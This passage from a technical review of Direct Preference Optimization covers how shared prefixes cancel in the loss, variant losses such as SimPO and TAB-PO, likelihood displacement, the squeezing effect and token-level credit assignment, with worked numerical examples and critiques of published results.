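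*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified case in which training changes only the model's last layer and the two outputs differ only in their last token. In this case, a longer prefix makes the outputs' log-probabilities more likely to rise or fall together. Shared openings can therefore affect training even though they never appear in the DPO margin.

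### Losses that leave a remainder

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the DPO margin as a sum over tokens, with every token multiplied by the same β. When a preference loss is written as a sum over tokens, the coefficient of a shared prefix token is its weight in the preferred output minus its weight in the dispreferred one. In DPO, both weights are 1 before multiplication by β, so the coefficient is 0.

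Length averaging, as in SimPO, gives each token a weight of one over the length of its output. The coefficient of a prefix token becomes

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}$$

which is zero only when the outputs are equally long. Suppose that in the worked pair the prefix has 30 tokens and the whole outputs have 40 and 50. SimPO has no reference model, so its difference, before the scaling by β and the target gap, is

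$$\frac{-16}{40} - \frac{-18}{50} = -0.40 + 0.36 = -0.04$$

The prefix contributes −12 × (1/40 − 1/50) = −0.06 and the endings contribute +0.02, so the total is −0.04. SimPO therefore treats the pair as one that the model ranks wrongly because of the shared prefix, even though the endings slightly favour the preferred output.

The shared prefix also leaves a remainder in the gradient. In this pair, training pushes each prefix token up a fifth as hard as a token of the preferred ending (0.005 against 0.025). If the preferred output were the longer one, training would push the prefix down instead. The SimPO difference also depends on which tokens count as the prompt. Moving the 30 shared tokens into the prompt would leave endings of 10 and 20 tokens, with averages of −0.4 and −0.3, so the SimPO difference would go from −0.04 to −0.10. DPO's difference would stay at 1.8.

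Token weights can have a similar effect. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight of tokens in the dispreferred output if penalising them would probably interfere with good behaviour, and leaves the preferred output unchanged. A shared prefix token with weight $w_t$ then has a coefficient of $1 - w_t$. In the worked pair, a weight of 0.6 on the whole prefix and 1 on the dispreferred ending reduces the difference from 1.8 to 1.6. If the prefix weight is below 1, the loss directly rewards the model for making the shared prefix more likely.

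Adding a supervised term does this more strongly. The term $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ covers the entire preferred output, including the prefix, and subtracts no second output. In the worked pair it equals 16λ, of which 12λ comes from the prefix. Many recipes add such a term to DPO, so the prefix is often trained directly by the supervised term rather than by the comparison.

### Shared tokens the model is unsure of

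Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, state the cancellation explicitly and identify a drawback. They train models to extract structured records from messages between patients and clinicians (the PV-Miner dataset) and from scientific texts (SciERC). The models write the records in JSON, a format full of brackets, quotation marks and field names. Each dispreferred output is a valid record with one realistic error, such as a label the model often confuses with the right one, so it is nearly identical to the preferred output.

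Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a probability of only 0.4 to a token in the correct output, before the divergence point. When the model writes its own answer, it will often get this token wrong. But the token appears in both outputs, so DPO does nothing to raise its probability.

Fodeh and colleagues also derive what happens after the divergence point, where brackets and field names do not cancel. Part of each update then goes to formatting instead of to the tokens that decide whether a record is right, which they call gradient dilution. These decisive tokens make up about 20.0% of the correct outputs in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. Such counts probably exaggerate the dilution, because a bracket that the model predicts with a probability of 0.999 has a gradient close to zero. But Fodeh and colleagues also measured gradients during training and found that a visible share went to formatting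 under DPO and its variants.

Their remedy is a supervised term with a filter. Let $G$ be the set of tokens in the preferred output to which the model currently gives a probability below a threshold τ. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TAB-PO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|G|} \sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

If $G$ is empty, the second term is zero. In the main experiments, τ was 0.87 and λ was 0.5. The token with a probability of 0.4 adds 0.92 to the sum whether it comes before or after the divergence point, and a token with a probability of 0.9 adds nothing.

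On SciERC, Fodeh and colleagues tested how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified relations between terms, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The fine-tuned model scored 50.55, compared with 51.06 after DPO and 56.63 after TAB-PO. Across both datasets and six models, TAB-PO beat the best of six other methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. On PV-Miner, however, IPO lowered the same Llama model's score for broad labels from 79.10 to 12.75. That looks more like the result of a bad setting than a fair measure of IPO, so some of the results TAB-PO was compared against may have been weak.

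These results support adding a supervised term in this kind of task, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the shared prefix. The ablations vary the threshold, the weight and the construction of the pairs, but none limits the extra term to one side of the divergence point. One ablation is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Lowering τ to 0.25 leaves fewer tokens in $G$ and so brings the loss closer to plain DPO. One would therefore expect a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on PV-Miner to score between DPO's 74.80 and TAB-PO's 80.49, but it scored 61.58.

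### The mask in Marco-o1 v2

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba built preference pairs from search trees. A program expanded partial solutions step by step, using stock phrases such as a statement that the task needs to be broken down. They paired a path to a correct answer, as the preferred output, with a path to a wrong answer from the same tree. Such paths share their first steps. Yin and colleagues believed that this overlap harms DPO, so they chose pairs with the shortest possible common prefix and masked what remained of it. The mask sets the log-probabilities of the shared tokens to zero, as programs do for padding.

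They say the mask stops the shared prefix tokens from contributing to the gradient, but in plain DPO those tokens already contribute nothing. The mask also does not remove the identical tokens that do contribute. In their example, the words "answer is" come after the divergence in both outputs and have different values in each.

Yin and colleagues did not test the mask on plain DPO, however. They added their changes one at a time to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the mask came last. By then the loss was conservative DPO plus a supervised term with a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy before and after they added the mask, along with the share of questions on which the model never reached an answer:

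| Benchmark | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | No answer without mask | No answer with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.8% | 87.2% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.6% | 51.0% | 8.60% | 5.80% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 10.0% | 8.0% | 31.67% | 38.33% |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 8.6% | 12.6% | 9.00% | 10.20% |
| Instructions in Chinese | 72.3% | 72.0% | 1.15% | 1.15% |
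| Instructions in English | 78.9% | 77.2% | 1.90% | 1.90% |
| Instructions in other languages | 78.1% | 79.1% | 2.22% | 1.36% |

With the mask, accuracy rose on four benchmarks and fell on three. The gain on MATH was 12 questions out of 500, and the loss on AIME was about one question out of 60. Earlier changes had already produced most of the improvement. On Blocksworld, they cut the share of questions without an answer from 93.6% after plain DPO to 9.0%, and the share rose slightly with the mask.

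Chance could explain this pattern, since two training runs rarely give identical results, and Yin and colleagues report one figure per benchmark without error bars. If the mask did have an effect, it most likely came through the supervised term. Conservative DPO can't be the reason, because its loss depends only on the margin. A program that applies one mask to both parts of the loss would stop training the model to write the shared opening. If the program also averages the supervised loss over the remaining tokens, each of them gets more weight. With 30 shared tokens and 10 others, the weight of each remaining token would rise from 1/40 to 1/10. Yin and colleagues describe the mask as a change to the DPO loss, but they don't say whether it also applied to the supervised term or which training software they used.

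A program can also depart from the formula through dropout or rounding. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, gives the two copies of a prefix slightly different log-likelihoods if the program computes them separately. As for rounding, the number format bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024, so a total of −602 would become −600 or −604. After a long prefix, a program that stored its totals in this format could lose a difference of 1.8 entirely, and masking the prefix would help. Anyone who suspects such a fault can turn dropout off and compute the DPO gradient of one batch with and without the mask. The two should agree up to rounding error.

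A broader mask gave a clearer result in *TD-DPO* (2026), which aims to make a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism care. When a test gave zero weight to the tokens that the two outputs share, the model's score fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and its outputs became longer and more repetitive. The paper concludes that shared tokens are necessary anchors for the model. The result doesn't contradict the proof, because the mask can also remove shared tokens after the divergence point, which do affect the loss. There may be a second reason. The test had to extend the method's token weights to both outputs, which implies that the normal version weights only one. If so, shared prefix tokens don't cancel in the normal version, and the mask removed the loss's direct effect on their probabilities.

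### Do shared openings confuse DPO?

Zhao, Min and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Beyond Step Pruning* (AAAI 2026). They write that shared prefixes can confuse the DPO loss, which in their view expects a large gap in likelihood between the two outputs. But they give the loss in its plain form, with summed log-ratios and no extra terms, so the proof applies directly, and a shared prefix changes neither the margin nor its gradient. The loss also doesn't need a large gap to start with, since margins normally begin at zero.

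Their example suggests a different problem. They sampled three solutions to one algebra question from Qwen2.5-7B and describe the openings as nearly identical. The solutions begin "We can use", "We will first" and "Expand", and all three go on to apply the binomial theorem. Compared token by token, the first two share only the word "We" and the third shares nothing with either, so almost none of this text cancels. If one solution turns out right and another wrong, DPO rewards the correct solution's way of introducing the theorem and penalises the other's, although both are fine. These effects should partly average out over many pairs, but the remaining noise could be a real nuisance, and a prefix mask would not remove it.

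The experiments in the paper do not test the claim. Each pair in the DPO baseline combined a preferred solution from an existing dataset with a wrong solution sampled from the model, so the two are unlikely to share a long opening. The proposed alternative uses step pairs, which are two candidate next steps that follow the same earlier steps. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.7% on six maths benchmarks when trained on all the available steps, and 52.5% when trained on whole solutions. But the two versions were trained on different texts, so shared openings may not be the cause of the difference.

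Step pairs are a good argument against the claim that long shared openings cause problems for DPO. Because a shared prefix cancels, DPO has the same loss whether the earlier steps count as part of the prompt or as the beginning of both outputs. A step pair is therefore equivalent to a pair of partial solutions that share every step except the last. If long shared openings caused problems, they would affect step pairs the most.

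### Computing the shared prompt once

A shared opening has no effect on the DPO loss, but a standard training program still spends time on it. The program processes the prompt twice, once with the preferred output and once with the dispreferred output. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) presents a way to avoid this duplication by placing the prompt and both outputs in one sequence.

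Two adjustments keep each output's log-probabilities the same as in separate runs. Normally, each token in a sequence can draw on all the tokens before it, so the dispreferred output, which comes last, could draw on the preferred one. Wang and Hegde block this with an attention mask, a table of which tokens may draw on which others. They also number the positions as if each output came immediately after the prompt. Unlike the mask in *Marco-o1 v2*, the attention mask controls which tokens the model can use and does not change the loss.

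If the prompt has $P$ tokens, each output has $C$ tokens and computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the best possible speed-up is

$$\frac{2(P + C)}{P + 2C}$$

This is 1.33 when prompt and output are equally long, and it approaches 2 for very long prompts. Wang and Hegde measured training examples per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The table compares their method with separate runs that use FlashAttention-3, a faster attention program that cannot handle the special mask. The ideal figures come from putting each dataset's median length ratio into the formula. In the last column, both methods also use packing, which fits several examples into one sequence to reduce padding.

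| Dataset | Prompt length ÷ output length | Ideal speed-up | Measured | Measured with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara (long conversations) | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF (short conversations) | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO (maths) | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (chat) | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
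| TLDR (Reddit summaries) | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

The two datasets with the largest shortfalls, HH-RLHF and TLDR, have short examples, for which fixed overhead takes up more of the time. Packing makes up part of the shortfall. It also changes how many examples go into each update, so Wang and Hegde tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Models trained with packing and a shared prompt scored between 7.0 and 7.4, and models trained in the ordinary way scored between 7.0 and 7.2.

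Wang and Hegde share only the prompt, but the same method would work for any opening tokens the two outputs have in common. Pairs from search trees may have hundreds of these tokens, so sharing them could save considerably more. Under plain DPO, the program could also skip their log-probabilities, but with length averaging or a supervised term it would still have to include them.

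## From 2024: preferred outputs that become less likely

DPO often makes preferred outputs less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They defined it as occurring when both the preference loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred outputs in the training data have fallen. Several groups had already reported it but disagreed about its cause and whether it does harm.

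When both outputs of a pair lose probability while the margin grows, other outputs must gain that probability. In the table, "other outputs" means everything else the model might write for the same prompt. The table uses probabilities much higher than those of real texts, and β is 0.1.

| | Preferred output | Dispreferred output | Other outputs | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.693 |
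| One possible result | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| Another possible result | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.939 | 0.30 | 0.554 |

In both results, the preferred output is 60 times as likely as the dispreferred one, up from 3 times, so the loss is the same. But in the last row, a third of the total probability has moved to outputs that no labeller compared. Razin and colleagues call this benign if those outputs are about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

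### Pairs a few tokens apart

In *Smaug* (February 2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked the falling likelihood of preferred outputs to pairs whose outputs are nearly identical, such as a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit. The drop comes from the identical tokens after the wrong digit, because their log-likelihood terms do not cancel in the loss.

A language model first computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Take a token $t$ that follows the digit in both outputs, with probability $p_w$ after the correct digit and $p_l$ after the wrong one. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. If the two contexts are so similar that an update moves the logit of $t$ equally in both,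 the net push on that logit is proportional to

$$(1 - p_w) - (1 - p_l) = p_l - p_w$$

After supervised fine-tuning, the model usually assigns $t$ a higher probability after the correct digit than after the wrong one. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80, the push is −0.15, so $t$ becomes less likely in both contexts. Tokens that were more likely after the error are pushed upwards. Over a long ending, the small falls can outweigh the gain at the correct digit. The effect would disappear if the model could adjust its predictions after each digit independently.

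Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall below the reference model. With $R(y)$ for the log-ratio of a whole output, it is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[R(y_w) - R(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -R(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the log-ratios are −2 for the preferred output and −5 for the dispreferred one. At β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 0.3 and its loss is 0.554. With λ = 5, the penalty subtracts 10 inside the square brackets, so the sigmoid's input falls to −0.7 and the loss rises to 1.103. While the penalty is active, training pushes the preferred output up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes the dispreferred one down. The shared prefix no longer cancels, so it is trained too.

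Fodeh and colleagues compared DPO-Positive with DPO on extracting structured records, which is a good test because the two outputs in each pair are nearly identical. DPO-Positive beat DPO at assigning broad labels in PV-Miner with all six models, but by less than a quarter of a point with five of them. At finding relations in SciERC, it did better with four models and worse with two. One likely weakness is that the penalty depends on the total for the whole output. If nine tokens each gain 0.1 and the decisive one loses 0.8, the total rises by 0.1 and there is no penalty.

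### A single token is enough

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when the outputs are short and are not near-copies of each other. Their prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the preferred and dispreferred answers were one token each. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they applied DPO to a single prompt in each run. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

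| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
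| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to an answer with the opposite meaning. The results were similar with IPO and with models that had not had supervised fine-tuning.

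The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, and it stores a vector called an unembedding for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding. If we hold the unembeddings fixed, DPO on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred one's.

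Suppose one coordinate of the unembeddings roughly records how affirmative a word is, with −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes", and suppose "No" and "Never" agree in every other coordinate. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then simply the affirmative one. Moving the hidden embedding half a unit that way has this effect:

| Token | Coordinate | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
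|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | −1.0 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Never (dispreferred) | −3 | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | +2 | +1.0 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

"No" has gone from 16 to 26 times as likely as "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which training also changes the unembeddings. The log-probability of the preferred token falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this sum is:

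$$\langle W_w, W_l \rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,\, l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second term is large when tokens that are already likely lie in the direction of the update, as "Yes" does in the example.

### Measuring similarity between whole outputs

For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model has a different one at every position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred output, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred output. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

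$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2 = \langle H_w,\; H_l - H_w \rangle$$

If $H_w$ is (3, 4) and $H_l$ is (4, 5), the score is 32 − 25 = 7. If $H_l$ is (4, −1), it is 8 − 25 = −17. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred output's likelihood. Hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions, so a long dispreferred output tends to have a large sum $H_l$ and a high score. A shared prefix cancels in $H_l - H_w$ but remains in the $H_w$ that multiplies this difference, which is another way an opening can affect training without entering the margin.

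The CHES score comes from a simplified theory that treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters, so Razin and colleagues tested it on real models. They ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its preferred outputs fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose.

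Ranking the same pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one output into the other, did not predict the falls in likelihood. This is evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, but weaker evidence against the argument about near-copies, since ordinary chat data probably has few pairs that differ by only a token or two.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

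The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

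DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training consisted of preferring one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". As the preferred refusals became less likely, part of their probability shifted to compliant answers.

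Razin and colleagues prevented this drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates went up. Keeping up to 15% also prevented the drop, but it returned when they kept more. Training on the full dataset with a supervised term added to the loss prevented it too, though this raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Throwing away 85% or more of a dataset is expensive if people were paid to label it. The low-scoring pairs were mostly those with one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. This works only when the responses fall into such categories. For general chat data, Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign, because DPO has improved many models in that setting.

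### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute the missing probability to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers a token's probability, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and nearly all the others lose probability.

The table shows one large step on four tokens, with a step size of 1. In the third column, training lowers the probability of the unlikely token D, and in the last column it lowers the probability of the likely token A.

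| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

D's probability was already near zero, yet pushing it down halves C's probability and adds 0.09 to A's. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the others. Squeezing is therefore worst when the dispreferred output is already unlikely, as it often is when the pairs come from people or other models. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason DPO works better on outputs sampled from the model being trained. DPO's weighting of pairs does not solve the problem, because every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely its dispreferred output is.

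Training on a preference pair pushes the preferred output up as well as the dispreferred output down. At the point where the outputs diverge, they have the same context, so the squeezing terms of the two pushes cancel, leaving a change that raises the logit of the preferred token and lowers that of the dispreferred one. After that point the contexts differ, and the terms no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing therefore seems to explain falls in long outputs better than the single-token falls. The cause of the single-token falls must lie in the embeddings, as Razin and colleagues argue, and their account is compatible with squeezing.

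Ren and Sutherland tested theirs on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every kind of output they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the preferred outputs. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each preferred output and recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at every position. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Probability had moved to the model's top next tokens, which were not necessarily those of a good answer. This may explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO. Eight epochs is a lot of preference training, so the effect should be milder in a typical run.

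Their remedy looks perverse at first. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the dispreferred outputs as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would not be pushing down outputs that were already unlikely. Two commercial models then compared its answers with those of a model that had the usual fine-tuning:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate according to ChatGPT | Win rate according to Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
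| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The size of the measured gain differs between judges. Using this method would be unwise where the dispreferred outputs are dangerous.

Later work extends the analysis to other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images as well as text and attributes it to "easy negatives", dispreferred outputs that the model already rates as poor. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the dispreferred output can be disproportionately large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

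*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the curvature of the loss, arguing that pushing outputs down makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. The explanation and the remedy both treat squeezing as a side effect of how training proceeds, so they leave the optimum of the DPO loss unchanged.

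### Is some fall to be expected?

Some of DPO's inventors take a calmer view. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that the usual recipe makes a fall in likelihood unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs, which makes those outputs typical of what it writes. But the average log-ratio over the reference model's own outputs can never be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

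In the earlier example with three outputs and β = 1, the log-ratios of the best model are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Their average, weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is −0.23, although the average reward rises from 1.10 to 1.53. The average log-ratio can therefore fall while the model improves.

This is a sound reason not to treat every fall as a fault. When the authors skipped supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred outputs stayed above zero, as the argument would suggest. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without that stage, so it can't be the only cause. The formula also gives only the sign of the change, not its size or which outputs gain. It is therefore consistent with both a slight drop in favour of better answers and the collapse of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The paper itself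 warns that DPO will shift probability from all of the data to "extrapolated responses", which could lead to overfitting.

### Adding a supervised term

The most direct remedy is to keep training on the preferred outputs during DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested this on reasoning problems with Llama-2-70B-chat. For each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), the model wrote 30 solutions. Pang and colleagues paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, up to ten pairs per problem, and trained on

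$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

with α = 1 and β = 0.1. They then repeated the process, using the newly trained model to write the next solutions and to serve as the next reference model. They did the same with multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH). The table shows test accuracy:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
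|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on the preferred solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the supervised term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| The same, after the last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

The single-round rows use the same pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. The supervised term added 11 points on GSM8K, 2 on ARC-Challenge and 5 on MATH. Supervised training before DPO did not give the same gains, and it lowered DPO's results on both maths tests.

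The supervised term starts out weaker than DPO but stays constant as the margin grows. For a solution of 200 tokens, it weights each token's log-probability by 1/200, or 0.005, whereas DPO's weight starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and falls to 0.005 at a margin of about 3. DPO also lowers the likelihood of a similar text, which works against raising the likelihood of the preferred solution. The supervised term avoids this conflict because it only raises the preferred solution's likelihood.

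On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the supervised term, which fits the idea that displacement was hurting accuracy. The other two tests fit that idea less well, because plain DPO slightly raised the likelihood of the preferred solutions and the supervised term still improved accuracy. The term must therefore do more than keep that likelihood from falling, perhaps because correct solutions are good training material. Pang and colleagues tested only tasks with a clear right answer, and they caution that the term may not be necessary when the outputs come from other models.

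A supervised term does not always raise the preferred outputs' likelihood either. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports average log-likelihoods from the third round of a similar process. They were −166 for preferred and −350 for dispreferred outputs without the term, and −126 and −222 with it. The term kept both kinds of output more likely but reduced the gap between them from 184 to 96.

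### Protecting single tokens

Fodeh and colleagues designed TAB-PO to prevent what they call preferred-token erosion, in which the correct output becomes more likely relative to the wrong one overall while some of its uncertain tokens become less likely. TAB-PO's supervised term covers only tokens with a probability below τ. Unlike DPO-Positive's penalty, this term responds to each token separately, so gains elsewhere in the output cannot offset a drop in the decisive token. During training, the term was most active on the tokens that determine labels and relations, especially early on.

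The ablations changed one setting at a time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first row of the table is plain DPO from the main comparison, and λ is the weight of the supervised term.

| Setting | Broad labels in PV-Miner (F1) | Relations in SciERC (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.80 | 39.56 |
| λ = 0.1, τ = 0.87 | 79.13 | 45.04 |
| λ = 0.5, τ = 0.87 (main setting) | 80.49 | 46.67 |
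| λ = 2.0, τ = 0.87 | 81.55 | 46.80 |
| λ = 0.5, τ = 0.25 | 61.58 | 43.13 |
| λ = 0.5, τ = 0.50 | 78.50 | 43.98 |
| λ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 80.31 | 46.33 |

Even a weak supervised term gives most of the improvement over DPO, and the strongest one does best on both tasks. The evidence for the filter is less clear. Raising τ to 0.95 brings more tokens into the term and barely changes the results, while lowering it makes them worse. The obvious next comparison is with a term that covers every token, as in the loss of Pang and colleagues, but the ablations don't include it. Using three dispreferred outputs for each input instead of one raised the PV-Miner score from 80.49 to 83.64, a larger gain than any change to λ or τ produced.

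## From April 2024: reading the log-ratio as a score for each token and step

A labeller judges a whole output, but DPO's implicit reward for that output is a sum of log-ratios, one per token. According to *From r to Q*, an April 2024 paper by some of DPO's inventors, each log-ratio in a perfectly trained model measures how much that token raises or lowers the expected quality of the finished text. If real models come close to this, preference training on whole outputs also produces a score for every token and every reasoning step, without anyone labelling them.

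### The value of a partial text

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole output as one choice, while the new one treats each token as an action in the reinforcement learning sense. The prompt and the tokens so far are the state $s_t$, the next token is the action $a_t$, and appending it gives the next state $s_{t+1}$. Each token may earn a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and labellers compare outputs by their total reward, following the Bradley-Terry model.

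The value of a partial text, $V^*(s)$, is the most that any model could expect to earn from that point on, after subtracting the KL penalty:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward still to come, and the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the text. Before the first output token, the value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in the DPO derivation. Once the text is finished, the value is zero.

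The best model raises the probability of a token according to the reward it earns and the change in value it causes:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When we add these terms over a whole output, every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

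$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

In the pencil problem from the first section, the third step wrongly divides 32 by 4 to get 6. This example assumes that β = 1 and that the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The table's second column gives an assumed probability that the reference model would go on to reach the right answer.

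| Latest step | Chance of a right answer | Value | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.62 | |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| 24 + 8 = 32 | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.16 |
| 32 ÷ 4 = 6 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

The wrong step has by far the lowest score, although the only reward comes at the end. The four scores add up to −0.62, the total reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.62. A correct solution to the same problem would have the same starting value but a reward of 1, so its scores would add up to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The two totals differ by exactly 1, the difference between the rewards, because the starting value cancels.

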